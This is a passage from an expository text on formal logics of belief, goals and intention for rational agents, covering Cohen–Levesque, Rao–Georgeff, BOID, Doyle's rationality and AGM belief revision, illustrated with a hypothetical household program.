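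Since every goal world is also a belief world, BEL(φ) implies GOAL(φ). Someone who is sure that the sun will rise therefore has the sunrise as a goal. The word "goal" is misleading here, because her goal worlds are the futures she has settled on, and they include whatever she thinks will come with them.

Meyer and colleagues present the construction in a slightly simplified form. Here ◇ means "now or later", □ means "from now on", ∨ means "or" and U means "until":

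AGOAL(φ) = GOAL(◇φ) ∧ BEL(¬φ)

PGOAL(φ) = AGOAL(φ) ∧ [AGOAL(φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ))]

INTEND(φ) = PGOAL(φ) ∧ BEL(◇ the agent does something that results in φ)

An *achievement goal* (AGOAL) is some φ that the agent wants to become true and believes is false now. The belief condition rules out intending what one believes is already true, but it is too strong. Someone who can't remember whether she locked the door can intend that it be locked, although she doesn't believe that it is unlocked. Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin therefore require only that the agent not believe φ. They also make the goal to *believe* φ at some point, because the agent can't drop the goal as achieved until she believes φ. On their definition, a general who is sure he will never learn whether his message arrived can't have its arrival as an achievement goal. This seems wrong, because people who write wills intend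 their heirs to inherit without expecting to find out whether they did.

PGOAL is a *persistent goal*, which the agent keeps until she believes that she has achieved it or that it will never come true. The original definition also lets her drop it for some other stated reason. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes home late without his key and plans to climb the wall. When another student opens the door, he can give up the climb, even though he hasn't done it and still could.

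The definition of INTEND also requires the agent to expect that her own action will bring about the result, which distinguishes intending it from merely waiting for it. The result φ must be true as soon as she has acted, so John can't intend to get his heater mended by ringing a plumber, because the heater is still broken when he puts the phone down. Sadek and Bretier proposed a version in which the result may come later, through someone else's action.

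The simplified definition also excludes Bratman's cyclist, who intends to stop at the bookshop but doesn't believe he will. The original definition is more lenient because it makes intention a persistent goal to have done something that brings φ about, right after believing that one was about to do it. The agent aims to have that belief just before acting, but can have the intention without believing this yet.

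Munindar Singh raised three problems for the original theory in 1992, and Creel, Menzel and Ioerger tried to solve them in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007). One concerns a theorem about when persistent goals come true. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a persistent goal for ever. Suppose an agent never comes to believe her persistent goal impossible, and is right whenever she believes she has achieved it. She must eventually drop the goal, which she can do only if she believes she has achieved it. Since that belief is correct, the goal comes true. The proof does not require her to do anything. Creel and colleagues keep Cohen and Levesque's assumption and add that a committed agent will eventually adopt a plan she believes will work, unless she gives up the goal as impossible.

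Singh also pointed out that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Suppose John's program has just sounded an alarm on purpose. To intend to sound it again, it has to believe it has not just done so, which is false. Creel and colleagues answer that each action should have its own expected outcome. The second alarm is meant to warn people within earshot now, some of whom may have been too far away to hear the first.

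This is a sensible idea, but their definition doesn't achieve it. They define an outcome as a set of complete histories, so a history has the outcome at all times or at none. Suppose that in each of the program's goal worlds, it has just sounded the alarm and will sound it again with outcome s. Each of these histories is already in s, so the first alarm also counts as "sounding the alarm with outcome s", and the definition still forbids the new intention. The repair would work if outcomes were sets of moments within histories, because an outcome such as "the people within earshot at nine o'clock have heard the alarm" could then be false after the first alarm and true after the second.

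The remaining problem is that the theory requires an agent to believe that she is about to perform the whole sequence of her actions, so she has to know the exact sequence in advance. If she intends to cook dinner and do the laundry, she must already know how she will interleave the steps. Creel and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing weak from strong intentions. An agent has a weak intention if she is committed to bringing something about, perhaps without a full plan. A strong intention also requires her to believe that she is now carrying out a plan that will succeed.

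### Intention as a separate attitude

Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) treats intention as a third basic attitude, as Bratman had recommended, instead of defining it. It adds axioms that relate intention to beliefs and goals.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a world is a tree with one past and many possible futures. Its branches are the courses of action still open to the agent. An agent that is uncertain about the facts has several such trees, one for each way the facts might be. Suppose John's program wants milk and knows that the shop is open. In its belief tree, some branches lead to milk because the program places an order, and others don't. If it is unsure whether the shop is open, it has another belief tree in which the shop is closed and no branch leads to milk. Rao and Georgeff compare this to the decision trees in decision theory, which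 also separate points where the agent chooses from points where chance determines the outcome.

The formula optional(ψ) means that ψ is true on at least one branch, and inevitable(ψ) means that it is true on every branch. The agent has separate sets of belief trees, goal trees and intention trees. It believes whatever is true in all its belief trees, and the same rule applies to its goals and intentions. The program's intention to get milk is INTEND(inevitable ◇milk), because it gets milk at some point on every branch of its intention trees.

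The condition that connects the three sets is *strong realism*. Every belief tree must have a pruned version, with some branches possibly removed, among the goal trees, and every goal tree must have a pruned version among the intention trees. So the agent narrows down its options by wanting some of them, and narrows them further by committing itself. Two axioms follow:

GOAL(optional ψ) → BEL(optional ψ)

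INTEND(optional ψ) → GOAL(optional ψ)

The axiom about beliefs holds because every belief tree has a goal tree that is a pruned version of it. That goal tree has a branch on which ψ is true, and pruning only removes branches, so the belief tree contains the same branch.

An agent therefore believes that it has a way to achieve what it intends, but it may doubt that it will. This allows for Bratman's cyclist, who believes that he can stop at the bookshop but suspects that he will ride past.

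Strong realism is too strict in another respect. If John's program is unsure whether the shop is open, one of its belief trees has no branch that leads to milk. No pruning of that tree makes milk inevitable, so the program can't intend to get milk until it is certain that it can. People often intend to catch a train without knowing whether it is running. Cohen and Levesque's logic allows this, because the agent can select the belief worlds in which the train runs. The later coherence condition of van Zee and colleagues is also weaker, requiring only that the agent consider it possible to carry out all its intentions together.

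Both logics fit Bratman's view that the player with two video games, who knows that nobody can hit both targets, cannot rationally intend to hit each of them. If she did, she would have to aim at a future with two hits. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, every goal world would then contain two hits, though no belief world does. In Rao and Georgeff's, she would have to believe that some branch contains two hits. Anyone who agrees with McCann that such intentions can be rational has to weaken both logics.

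Rao and Georgeff add several axioms about how intentions work. An agent that intends to perform a simple action now does perform it, or at least attempts it. (Meyer and colleagues find this rather strict, since an agent might reasonably wait a little.) The agent also believes that it has the intentions it has. Finally, it doesn't put things off for ever:

INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ)

As printed, this last axiom makes the system inconsistent. A logical truth such as "it is raining or it isn't" is true in every tree, so the agent always intends it. The axiom requires the agent to stop intending it at some point, which is impossible. Rao and Georgeff mention that one could limit the axiom to intentions about actions, to allow for agents that want to keep something as it is. Some limit of this kind is needed anyway to avoid the inconsistency. The rain example also shows that these agents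 can intend what they believe is already true, which Cohen and Levesque's agents can't.

### The dentist and the three forms of realism

Writers on these logics use "realism" for several ways of fitting goals to beliefs, but disagree on their names. Meyer and colleagues use "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's condition, while Rao and Georgeff use it for their own. Meyer and colleagues also describe *weak realism*, which they attribute to Sadek and which requires only that the belief worlds and goal worlds overlap.

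| Form of realism | Condition | Axiom | Must the woman have pain as a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque's | Every goal world is a belief world | BEL(φ) → GOAL(φ) | Yes |
| Rao and Georgeff's | Every belief tree has a pruned version among the goal trees | GOAL(optional ψ) → BEL(optional ψ) | No |
| Weak | At least one goal world is a belief world | BEL(φ) → ¬GOAL(¬φ) | No |

None of them lets her have a *painless* filling as a goal while she is convinced that fillings always hurt. Each requires at least one goal world to fit her beliefs, and such a world can't contain a painless filling.

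In Cohen and Levesque's logic, suppose a patient believes □(f → p), where f is the proposition that her tooth gets filled and p is the proposition that she is in pain. Every belief world with a filling then also contains pain. Her goal worlds are all belief worlds and all contain a filling, so they all contain pain. She isn't in pain yet, so she has an achievement goal of being in pain.

The logic can block the inference only at the next step. Suppose she hears about a good anaesthetic next week. She will then keep the goal of having the filling and drop the goal of being in pain, although she won't have suffered any pain and won't believe that pain is impossible. So being in pain was never a persistent goal, and she never intended it.

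If nobody tells her about the anaesthetic, she goes on believing that the filling will hurt, so she keeps the goal of being in pain until she is in the dentist's chair and believes that she has achieved it. She also expects her own action to result in pain, so by the simplified definition she intends the pain. Rao and Georgeff object to the original theory on the same grounds.

Whether she intends pain today therefore depends on what she will learn next week. Two women with the same beliefs and goals today could have different intentions because only one will hear about the anaesthetic. This is awkward for a designer, who needs to find an agent's intentions in its present state. It also casts doubt on Meyer and colleagues' reported result that agents who are aware of their preferences are also aware of their persistent goals and intentions. An agent who will keep a goal may not believe that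 she will, in which case she has a persistent goal without believing that she has one.

The escape clause makes the problem worse. Suppose it lets her drop the goal of being in pain if she gives up the filling or stops believing that the filling will hurt. Then pain counts as a persistent goal even for the woman who will hear about the anaesthetic. One can't simply ban such clauses, because the visit to the dentist needs a similar one so that she drops the visit if she gives up the filling.

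Rao and Georgeff block the inference earlier. Strong realism requires every belief tree to have a pruned version among the goal trees, but it allows extra goal trees that aren't pruned from any belief tree. The woman can have an extra goal tree in which the filling is painless. The filling is then inevitable in all her goal trees but pain isn't, so she has the filling as a goal without having the pain as one. The same reasoning applies to her intention trees, however firmly or long she believes that fillings hurt. She can still use that belief when planning, for example by taking a strong painkiller with her.

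The solution depends entirely on the extra trees, which represent situations that she believes are impossible. If all her goal trees fit her beliefs, pain would be inevitable in every one of them and would be a goal again. The logic allows an extra tree without pain but doesn't require one. It also allows a tree in which her tooth gets filled without a visit to the dentist, and if she has that tree, she doesn't intend the visit either. A designer has to include the painless tree and leave out the one without the visit, and to do that must already know that the visit, not the pain, is the means of getting the tooth filled.

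Both logics include unwanted *logical* consequences in what an agent aims at. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, someone who intends to post a letter also intends to post it or burn it, since "she posts it or burns it" is true in every tree in which she posts it. Meyer and colleagues describe an alternative by Su and others that doesn't define preferences by a single set of worlds. It keeps side effects out, but an agent who prefers A and B together need not prefer A. Meyer and colleagues consider this a drawback. It may not be a serious one, since the designer of the two robots wanted both ends of the table lifted without wanting the left end lifted.

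### How long should an agent keep an intention?

Cohen and Levesque make persistence part of the definition of intention. Rao and Georgeff treat it as a separate policy, so that a designer can choose between several. They describe three, each of which requires the agent to keep INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) until some condition holds:

- Blind commitment: until BEL(φ)
- Single-minded commitment: until BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)
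- Open-minded commitment: until BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)

Suppose John's program intends to get milk. The table shows when it may give up the intention.

| Commitment | The milk has arrived | No shop can deliver any | John no longer wants milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Yes | No | No |
| Single-minded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-minded | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Strong realism doesn't let an agent keep a goal that it no longer believes achievable, so an open-minded program can give up when no shop can deliver, even though its condition mentions only goals. Rao and Georgeff also suggest mixing the policies. An agent could be open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means, so it could stop wanting milk but wouldn't keep reconsidering which shop to use.

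Under strong realism, a program that intends to get milk must believe that it can. Under blind commitment, it can't give up that intention until it believes that the milk has arrived. A program bound by both constraints therefore can't accept that the shops have run out, whatever anyone tells it. A designer who wanted the program to be persistent but still able to learn that milk is unavailable would have to weaken either the commitment or the realism.

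Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has achieved what it intended, given that it can't keep the intention for ever. If its beliefs are true, it will have achieved it. The other two kinds of agent reach the same result if they go on believing that the goal is achievable, or go on having it as a goal. But the proofs never use the axiom that agents act on their intentions, so they would also work for an agent that did nothing. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this weakness, which resembles Singh's complaint about Cohen and Levesque's theorem. They add a theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only actions it intends and never loses its belief that those actions lead to the goal, which assumes that nothing goes unexpectedly wrong.

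Branching time also helps with a puzzle that Drew McDermott raised in 1982. A hero plans to rescue Nell, a girl tied to a railway track. He concludes that she will be rescued, decides that there is no longer a problem, and drops his plan. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, he believes only that she will be rescued on the branches where he carries out his plan. On other branches he doesn't carry it out, so he still has a reason to act.

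### Acting when attitudes conflict

Neither logic allows conflicting goals, so an agent has to settle conflicts among its desires before they become goals. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) describes a design called BOID that does this. Each of the four attitudes in the title has its own component, made up of rules such as "if it rains, the streets are wet". The components pass their conclusions to one another, and the agent resolves conflicts between components by a fixed order of precedence.

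Beliefs take priority over desires when the two conflict. If you think that it will rain and that rain will make you wet, you have to conclude that you will get wet, even if you don't want to. Broersen and colleagues take this example from the philosopher Richmond Thomason and contrast it with someone who believes that a fence is white and wants it to be green. Her belief and desire don't conflict, because the belief is about the present and the desire is about the future, and she can paint the fence.

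The other three attitudes can follow in any of six orders. Suppose the wiring in John's flat can power only one large appliance. The program intends to run the washing machine, has an obligation to charge a neighbour's bicycle because John promised, and desires to have the heater on.

| Order after beliefs | What the program powers | Type of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions, obligations, desires | Washing machine | Stable, social |
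| Intentions, desires, obligations | Washing machine | Stable, selfish |
| Obligations, intentions, desires | Bicycle | Social |
| Obligations, desires, intentions | Bicycle | Unstable, social |
| Desires, intentions, obligations | Heater | Selfish |
| Desires, obligations, intentions | Heater | Unstable, selfish |

A stable agent ranks its intentions above both its obligations and its desires, while an unstable one ranks them below both. A social agent ranks obligations above desires, and a selfish one does the opposite. The order of the lower-ranked attitudes matters when a higher-ranked one no longer applies. For example, the two programs that would have charged the bicycle act differently if it is already charged.

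These orders are as rigid as Alice's way of choosing a house. A stable program will finish washing some towels while frost bursts the pipes, because no desire, however strong, can override an intention. Broersen and colleagues also allow partial orders, which leave some kinds of attitude unranked, but those ignore the stakes too. The rationality axioms of Grant and colleagues take the stakes into account by assigning values to goals and costs to actions.

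Beliefs must also take priority over desires when the two conflict indirectly. Suppose the program believes that John is out, has a rule to believe that he is in whenever the lights are on, and wants the lights on to deter burglars. If it reasons as though the lights were already on, it may conclude that John is in. Broersen and colleagues rule this out by requiring an agent to keep applying every belief rule that it would have applied without the desire. The program can still aim to have the lights on, but it must keep believing that John is out.

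BOID also offers a third way to handle the dentist example. Broersen and colleagues suggest that the belief component should include its input in its output, while the obligation, intention and desire components should not. The woman's desire component produces the filling, and her belief component receives this and adds the pain. The desire component then receives the pain but doesn't include it in its output, so the pain never becomes a desire. A separate planning component can produce the visit to the dentist. If the agent keeps track of which component produced each conclusion, it can tell a means from a side effect, which it couldn't do from the implications alone.

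According to Doyle, an agent can act before it resolves conflicts among its attitudes, which may come from different sources. Until it changes some of them, its actions can be rational only relative to a subset of its attitudes, so it chooses a subset and acts on that. Doyle calls this *representational self-government* because the action represents the attitudes that the agent chose.

Suppose three people have told John's program how to set the heater. John prefers medium to low, his guest prefers high to medium, and his landlord, who pays for the electricity, prefers low to high. If the program adopts all three preferences, they form a circle. Any two of them are consistent, but each pair recommends something different:

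- John's and the guest's preferences rank high first.
- The guest's and the landlord's rank low first.
- The landlord's and John's rank medium first.

So telling the program to keep as many attitudes as possible doesn't settle which to keep, since each pair leaves out one. Doyle says that an agent can choose the subset rationally or by a rule in its constitution. To choose rationally, the program needs preferences about whose wishes to follow, and those may conflict too. A constitutional rule, such as ignoring guests when they disagree with residents, avoids this regress. A BOID order is another such rule. The program in John's flat can keep the guest's preference and act on it once the landlord changes his mind, which a program that deletes the losing attitude can't do.

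The program also has to stick to its choice for a while. If it picked a new pair every few minutes, it might turn the heater from low to medium to please John, then to high to please the guest, then back to low to please the landlord. It could go on like this all evening, even though the preferences it acted on at each step were consistent.

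## Does logic govern reasoning, or only describe a coherent mind?

If John's program believes that rain wets the windowsill and that the sill is dry, and then learns that it is raining, logic doesn't settle which belief it should give up. The sill may have got wet since the program last checked, someone may have put up an awning, or the rain sensor may be broken.

Gilbert Harman distinguishes inference from implication. Implication is a relation between propositions that holds whether or not anyone thinks about them, while inference is a change in someone's attitudes. A woman who notices that her beliefs imply something absurd can accept the absurdity or give up one of the beliefs, and the implication holds either way. She also doesn't have to draw every conclusion that follows from her beliefs. "It is raining" implies "it is raining or the milk is sour", and any other sentence could follow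 the "or". A program that stored all of these conclusions would fill its memory with useless ones.

Doyle accepts the objection. He points out that a proof is a fixed structure, while reasoning happens over time and can add or drop beliefs, desires and intentions. He therefore uses logic to describe the agent's state at each moment. He remarks that one could also formalise meteorology in logic without turning the weather into a series of logical operations. The program's beliefs can be consistent and deductively closed both before and after it learns of the rain, even though it dropped a belief in between. So the logic of its states can be ordinary even though its reasoning is nonmonotonic.

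Doyle's standard for the step from one state to the next is rationality. He treats a step of reasoning as an action that changes only the agent's own state, and in the simplest case the agent should take the step with the highest expected utility. His example is his habit of packing his car in the morning on the assumption that it works. Let c be the effort of packing and starting the car, C the much greater effort of checking the engine and everything else, and p the probability that the car works. Making the assumption takes c, plus C if the car turns out to be broken, so the expected effort is c + (1 − p)C. Doubting it takes C whether or not the car works. He should therefore make the assumption if pC > c.

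If packing takes two minutes and checking takes forty, an agent should assume that the car works whenever the probability is above 5%. At 10%, the agent would therefore believe something that is probably false. The calculation seems a good reason to try the key but a poor reason to believe that the car will start. Doyle does reject assumptions that an agent makes only because they are pleasant, which he calls wishful thinking, or only because they are probable. Tautologies, for example, are certain, but most are not worth the effort of assuming.

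Doyle's standard also takes a lot of computation to apply. An agent may know that a chess position determines whether it has a forced win and still be unable to work out the answer, so it often can't calculate the value of a line of thought. Doyle therefore leaves many inferences to the agent's constitution, so that they happen automatically.

### Logical conditions for mixed attitudes

If logic describes states, one would like to know what consistency means for a state that mixes beliefs, preferences and intentions. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, define it without using the contents of the attitudes at all. They start from a *theory of rationality*, which is just a set T of states that someone counts as rational. (They call a state a "constitution", which is not what Doyle means by the word.) A state S may then meet three conditions:

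- S is *consistent* if some rational state contains everything in S.
- S is *complete* if S contains everything in some rational state.
- S is *closed* if it contains every attitude that all the rational states containing S have in common.

An agent in a consistent state could become rational just by adding attitudes, and one in a complete state could do so just by dropping them. A closed state contains every attitude it *entails*.

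Philosophers call people *akratic* if they don't intend to do what they believe they ought to do. Suppose John's program can hold only three attitudes: the belief that it ought to shut the window (O), the intention to shut it (I), and the intention to keep it open (K). Under the theory's two rules, the program must have I if it has O, and it must not have both I and K.

| State | Rational? | Consistent? | Closed? |
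|---|---|---|---|
| Empty; I; K; or O and I | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| O | No | Yes | No |
| O and K | No | No | No |
| I and K | No | No | No |
| O, I and K | No | No | Yes |

Every state in the table is complete, because the empty state is rational. The program with only O is akratic because it lacks an intention, but its attitudes don't conflict. The program with O and K does have a conflict, although neither rule mentions that pair. The state with all three attitudes is trivially closed, because no rational state contains it, so it entails every attitude, and it already has them all.

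Transitive preference works in the same way. If the program prefers medium heat to low and high to medium, transitivity requires it to prefer high to low. Without that third preference, its state is consistent but not closed. If it prefers low to high instead, its state is inconsistent. A stricter theory might also require the program to rank every pair of settings, in which case a program that only preferred medium to low would be incomplete.

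These conditions don't determine how an agent should repair its state. The akratic program could form the intention to shut the window or stop believing that it ought to. The philosopher John Broome thinks most requirements of rationality are *wide scope*, meaning they rule out a combination of attitudes but leave open which of them should change. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has questioned this. On a *narrow-scope* reading, anyone who has the belief must form the intention. The definitions of Dietrich and colleagues fit Broome's reading, so Harman's objection applies to them as much as to the logic of belief.

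### Three classes of requirement

Most of the rules that philosophers and economists propose for rational attitudes belong to one of three classes. A *consistency requirement* forbids an agent to hold every attitude in a given set, such as a cycle of strict preferences. A *completeness requirement* makes an agent hold at least one attitude in a given set, such as preferring one option, preferring the other, or being indifferent. A *closedness requirement* makes an agent hold a certain attitude if it holds certain others. Transitivity for preferences, the rule against akrasia for intentions and Modus Ponens for beliefs are all closedness requirements.

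Dietrich and colleagues prove that, if T contains at least one state, a state is consistent exactly when it meets all of T's consistency requirements, complete exactly when it meets all the completeness requirements, and closed exactly when it meets all the closedness requirements. These requirements include everything that T's rational states have to obey, such as the ban on holding O and K together, not only the rules that someone wrote down.

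The proof for consistency has two cases. If no rational state contains all of S, then every rational state obeys the rule "do not hold all of S", so this rule is one of T's consistency requirements, and S breaks it. If some rational state does contain all of S, then S cannot include a forbidden combination, because that state would include it too, which is impossible.

A state can meet all three conditions and still be irrational. Suppose a theory has only one rule, that any program intending the window to be shut must also intend to use its motor or to message John. A program that intends only that the window be shut breaks this rule. Its state is still consistent, because it could add one of the missing intentions, and complete, because the empty state is rational. It is also closed, because some rational states with the first intention add only the motor and others add only the message,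 so they have nothing else in common. Doyle's information systems can't express this rule either, since they restrict states only by consistency and entailment.

### Can reasoning make an agent rational?

Broome complained that people who write about rationality tend to stop once they have described its requirements. They seem to assume that anyone who knows a requirement can reason their way to satisfying it, and he asked whether that is true.

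He uses "reasoning" to mean a process in which a person calls some of her attitudes to mind and forms a new one from them, following a rule that seems right to her. For example, thinking "Doctors recommend resting. So, I shall rest" takes her from a belief to an intention. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, represent such a rule as a pair (P, c). If the agent holds all the attitudes in P, it adds the attitude c, and it keeps applying its rules until they add nothing new. A rule cannot remove an attitude or start from the absence of one.

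With rules of this kind, an agent can always reach a closed state, because the designer can provide one rule for each closedness requirement. Far fewer are usually enough, since the agent can chain them. These rules never make a consistent state inconsistent, because any rational state that contains the agent's state already contains everything the rules could add.

Reasoning of this kind can't make an inconsistent state consistent, because it only adds attitudes. It can make every state complete, but except under trivial theories it will then make some consistent states inconsistent. Suppose a program must rank low heat against high, and its designer gives it the rule "always prefer low to high". The rule supplies the missing preference, but if the program already prefers high to medium and medium to low, its preferences become circular. The opposite rule would cause the same problem for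 a program with the opposite preferences. So no set of such rules makes an agent rational from every starting point, unless the theory allows a rational agent to hold every possible attitude at once.

Dietrich and colleagues call this message gloomy, but the result about consistency depends almost entirely on how Broome defines reasoning. He restricts it because someone with contradictory beliefs who explicitly concludes that she ought to give one up has only added a third belief to the two she had. Broome thinks automatic processes outside her control normally remove one of the original two. The philosopher Daniel Drucker defines reasoning more broadly. In his view, a man who concludes by argument that it isn't raining has also reasoned his way out of believing that it is. Dietrich and colleagues agree that the difficulty disappears if reasoning can start from, and end in, the absence of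 an attitude.

A program's designer decides which operations are automatic, so it matters little which ones count as "reasoning". In practice, the theorem still means that a program whose rules only add attitudes can't recover from a contradiction, so it needs some way to delete attitudes. Doyle's production rules can do this, as can a constitution that excludes certain combinations of attitudes.

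### Reasoning in attitudes and reasoning about them

Could one treat the logics of Cohen and Levesque or of Rao and Georgeff as rules for reasoning? Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, argue that this confuses two activities. Compare these two pieces of reasoning:

- I ought to pay taxes. So, I shall pay taxes.
- I believe that I ought to pay taxes. So, I intend to pay taxes.

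In the first, the speaker reasons *in* attitudes and forms an intention. In the second, she reasons *about* attitudes, drawing a conclusion about her own mind as an observer might. The only attitude this gives her is a belief about herself, which may be false because she may not have formed the intention yet.

A formula such as BEL(I ought to φ) → INTEND(φ) belongs with the second kind. It lets an observer infer an agent's intention from its belief, provided the agent is already rational in this respect. Reasoning in attitudes is most useful to an agent that isn't. An observer can also draw inferences about an irrational agent if it is predictable. If Ann always intends the opposite of what she believes she ought to do, an observer can reliably infer her intentions from her beliefs.

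Perhaps, then, an agent should follow entailments between the *contents* of its attitudes. This works fairly well for belief. If the program believes "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the sill is wet", it can also believe "the sill is wet". Dietrich and Staras explain that beliefs are meant to match the world, and the world obeys logic. But people believe more than their other beliefs entail when they generalise from experience. They may also believe less. For example, someone may believe of each horse in a race that it will lose, because each is likely to, without believing that all of them will lose, because one must win.

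The same method gives odd results for desires and intentions. An agent who intends to post a letter would come to intend to post it or burn it, and an agent with no desires would come to desire a tautology. The method doesn't apply to preferences, because a preference compares two propositions and entailment doesn't hold between one pair of propositions and another. It also fails when different attitudes are combined. Someone who hates the rain and believes that rain wets the sill has no reason to intend for the sill to be wet, although the contents of the first two attitudes entail the content of the third.

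Dietrich and Staras emphasise choice most. Suppose a woman intends to visit Venice and believes that she can get there only by boat or by train, and that both are equally good. She can reason to an intention to take either one. Her attitudes entail neither intention, since she could have formed the other instead. Belief doesn't normally allow this freedom. If she knew only that a friend had travelled to Venice by boat or by train, she couldn't settle the matter by choosing to believe that it was the boat.

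It is then hard to explain why she doesn't form both intentions, since the attitudes that led her to choose the boat would also support the train. She may first intend to take one or the other and leave the choice to some automatic process. She may stop because she remembers that she already plans to take the boat. Or her reasoning may depend on not yet having a rival intention. Dietrich and Staras doubt this last account because a person can't call an absence to mind. But a program can in effect do this by searching its memory. Doyle's reason "intend to use the motor unless you intend to send a message" works this way, so the objection has little force against his agents.

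### What a constitutive logic can govern

The claim that a constitutive logic governs revision may mean only that the logic limits the states in which a revision can end. On a stronger reading, the logic also determines which of those states the agent moves to.

The weaker reading is true of Doyle's agents. On that reading, the logic is more than a description, because a designer can build a program so that it never enters a state its logic rules out.

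How much this leaves open depends on the logic. Take the program that can hold only the four beliefs about rain and the windowsill, with the logic that includes Modus Ponens and rules out open contradictions. When it learns that it is raining, four permitted states include the new belief:

- It is raining.
- It is raining, and the sill is wet.
- It is raining, and the sill is not wet.
- It is raining, the sill is wet if it is raining, and the sill is wet.

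In the first two states, the program has needlessly lost both of its old beliefs, that rain wets the sill and that the sill is not wet. The third and fourth states each keep one of them. All four are closed and consistent, so the logic provides no grounds for choosing among them.

When a new belief conflicts with nothing in the agent's current state, the logic comes closer to governing reasoning, because exactly one smallest permitted state contains both the old state and the new belief. But the logic also permits larger states, and states that omit some old beliefs, so the agent needs a further rule for choosing the smallest state that keeps everything and adds the new belief.

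A constitution can include such rules. For example, the program might have a constitutive intention to keep what its sensors report and drop any generalisation that conflicts with those reports. If a sensor reported the dry sill, the program would have to move to the third state. The stronger reading can therefore be true of an agent's whole constitution, but it isn't true of the constitutive logic alone. Another designer could use the same logic with a rule to trust generalisations over sensors, and that program would move to the fourth state.

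## How should beliefs and desires change when new information arrives?

Most theories of how beliefs should change start from the *AGM* theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. They distinguished three kinds of change. In an *expansion* the agent adds a belief and drops nothing. In a *contraction* it drops a belief. In a *revision* it adds a belief and drops enough of the others to stay consistent. Koons (2017) lists their eight conditions for a rational revision in *AGM Postulates*. In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon condensed these into six for agents whose beliefs can be expressed as a single sentence of propositional logic.

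Let B be the sentence that sums up what the agent believes, N the new information, and B ∘ N the agent's beliefs after the revision. For any further sentence M, the six postulates are:

1. B ∘ N entails N.
2. If B and N are consistent with each other, B ∘ N is equivalent to B ∧ N.
3. If N is consistent, so is B ∘ N.
4. If two agents have equivalent beliefs and learn equivalent things, they end up with equivalent beliefs.
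5. (B ∘ N) ∧ M entails B ∘ (N ∧ M).
6. If (B ∘ N) ∧ M is consistent, B ∘ (N ∧ M) entails (B ∘ N) ∧ M.

The agent always accepts what it learns, keeps all its existing beliefs if nothing conflicts, and ignores differences of wording. The last two postulates together cover learning two things at once. Suppose John's program learns that it is raining and still considers it possible that John has his umbrella. Learning both facts in one message should then leave it with the same beliefs as learning about the rain and simply adding the belief that he has his umbrella.

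### Choosing the closest worlds

Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that a revision method satisfies these postulates exactly when it works by ranking worlds. For each consistent B there must be a complete and transitive ranking ≤_B that puts the worlds where B is true ahead of all others. The agent then keeps the closest worlds in which the new information is true:

worlds of (B ∘ N) = min(worlds of N, ≤_B)

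Suppose the program believes that rain wets the windowsill and that the sill is dry. Both beliefs can be true only if it is not raining. When the program learns that it is raining, the sill could be wet or dry. If rain with a wet sill is closer to its earlier beliefs, the program now believes the sill is wet. If rain with a dry sill is closer, it gives up the belief that rain wets the sill. If the two are equally close, it believes only that it is raining and has no view about the sill.

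Ranking possibilities by how many basic facts differ from what the program believed seems natural but can give a poor answer here. Rain with a dry sill changes one fact and rain with a wet sill changes two, so the program would conclude that rain doesn't wet the sill. The count leaves out the connection between rain and wetness, which is the belief most people would keep.

One can also recover the ranking from the agent's revisions. Suppose the agent learns only that either v or w is the actual world. If it still considers w possible afterwards, w is at least as close as v. *A General Katsuno-Mendelzon-Style Characterization of AGM Belief Base Revision* (2021) explains that, given the other four postulates, the last two are equivalent to a condition on learning "N or M". The agent must end up believing what it would have believed after learning N, what it would have believed after learning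 M, or only that one of those two results is correct. An agent that always picks the closest worlds satisfies this condition. In some other logics the ranking need not be transitive, and *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) works out a weaker condition to replace transitivity.

The six postulates still allow some very odd agents. If all the worlds that B excludes are tied, then when the program learns anything that contradicts its beliefs, it forgets everything except the new information and what follows from it. If no two of the excluded worlds are tied, the same information leaves exactly one world, so the program acquires an opinion about everything. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) points out that the postulates only mark out a range of acceptable methods.

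Doyle (1990), in *Rational Belief Revision*, reports that these extremes arise from two simple ways of keeping as much as possible. If the program believes that it isn't raining, and its beliefs are closed under logic, it also believes these two sentences:

- It isn't raining, or John's sister is in Lisbon.
- It isn't raining, or John's sister isn't in Lisbon.

Suppose a program believes that it isn't raining, along with everything that follows logically from its beliefs. It then believes both "either it isn't raining or John's sister is in Lisbon" and "either it isn't raining or John's sister isn't in Lisbon". When the program learns that it is raining, it can't keep both. If it keeps as large a set of old beliefs as it can, it keeps one of the two, and so forms a belief about whether John's sister is in Lisbon. If it keeps only what all the largest sets have in common, it loses both, along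 with almost everything else. Bernhard Nebel avoided the unwanted beliefs by revising a finite list of stored beliefs instead. The two sentences about Lisbon would not normally be on the list, so the program wouldn't usually have to choose between them.

Requiring an agent to accept whatever it learns is also questionable. If John's program receives a message that John is on the moon, it should suspect the message. Theories of *credibility-limited* revision let an agent reject such information. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) also examines what happens when the agent uses other kinds of ordering to choose the closest worlds. In an interval order, for example, world A can tie with B, and B with C, even though A is closer than C, as happens when differences are too small to notice.

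### How large is a change?

Doyle's agents store sets of attitudes, so he compares states instead of worlds. In his 1988 report, he calls a change *conservative* if no other state that would achieve the intended change is strictly closer to the present one. Any quasi-order can define closeness, even one that ranks all states as equally close, which makes every change conservative. The definition therefore constrains change very little until the designer chooses a measure of closeness.

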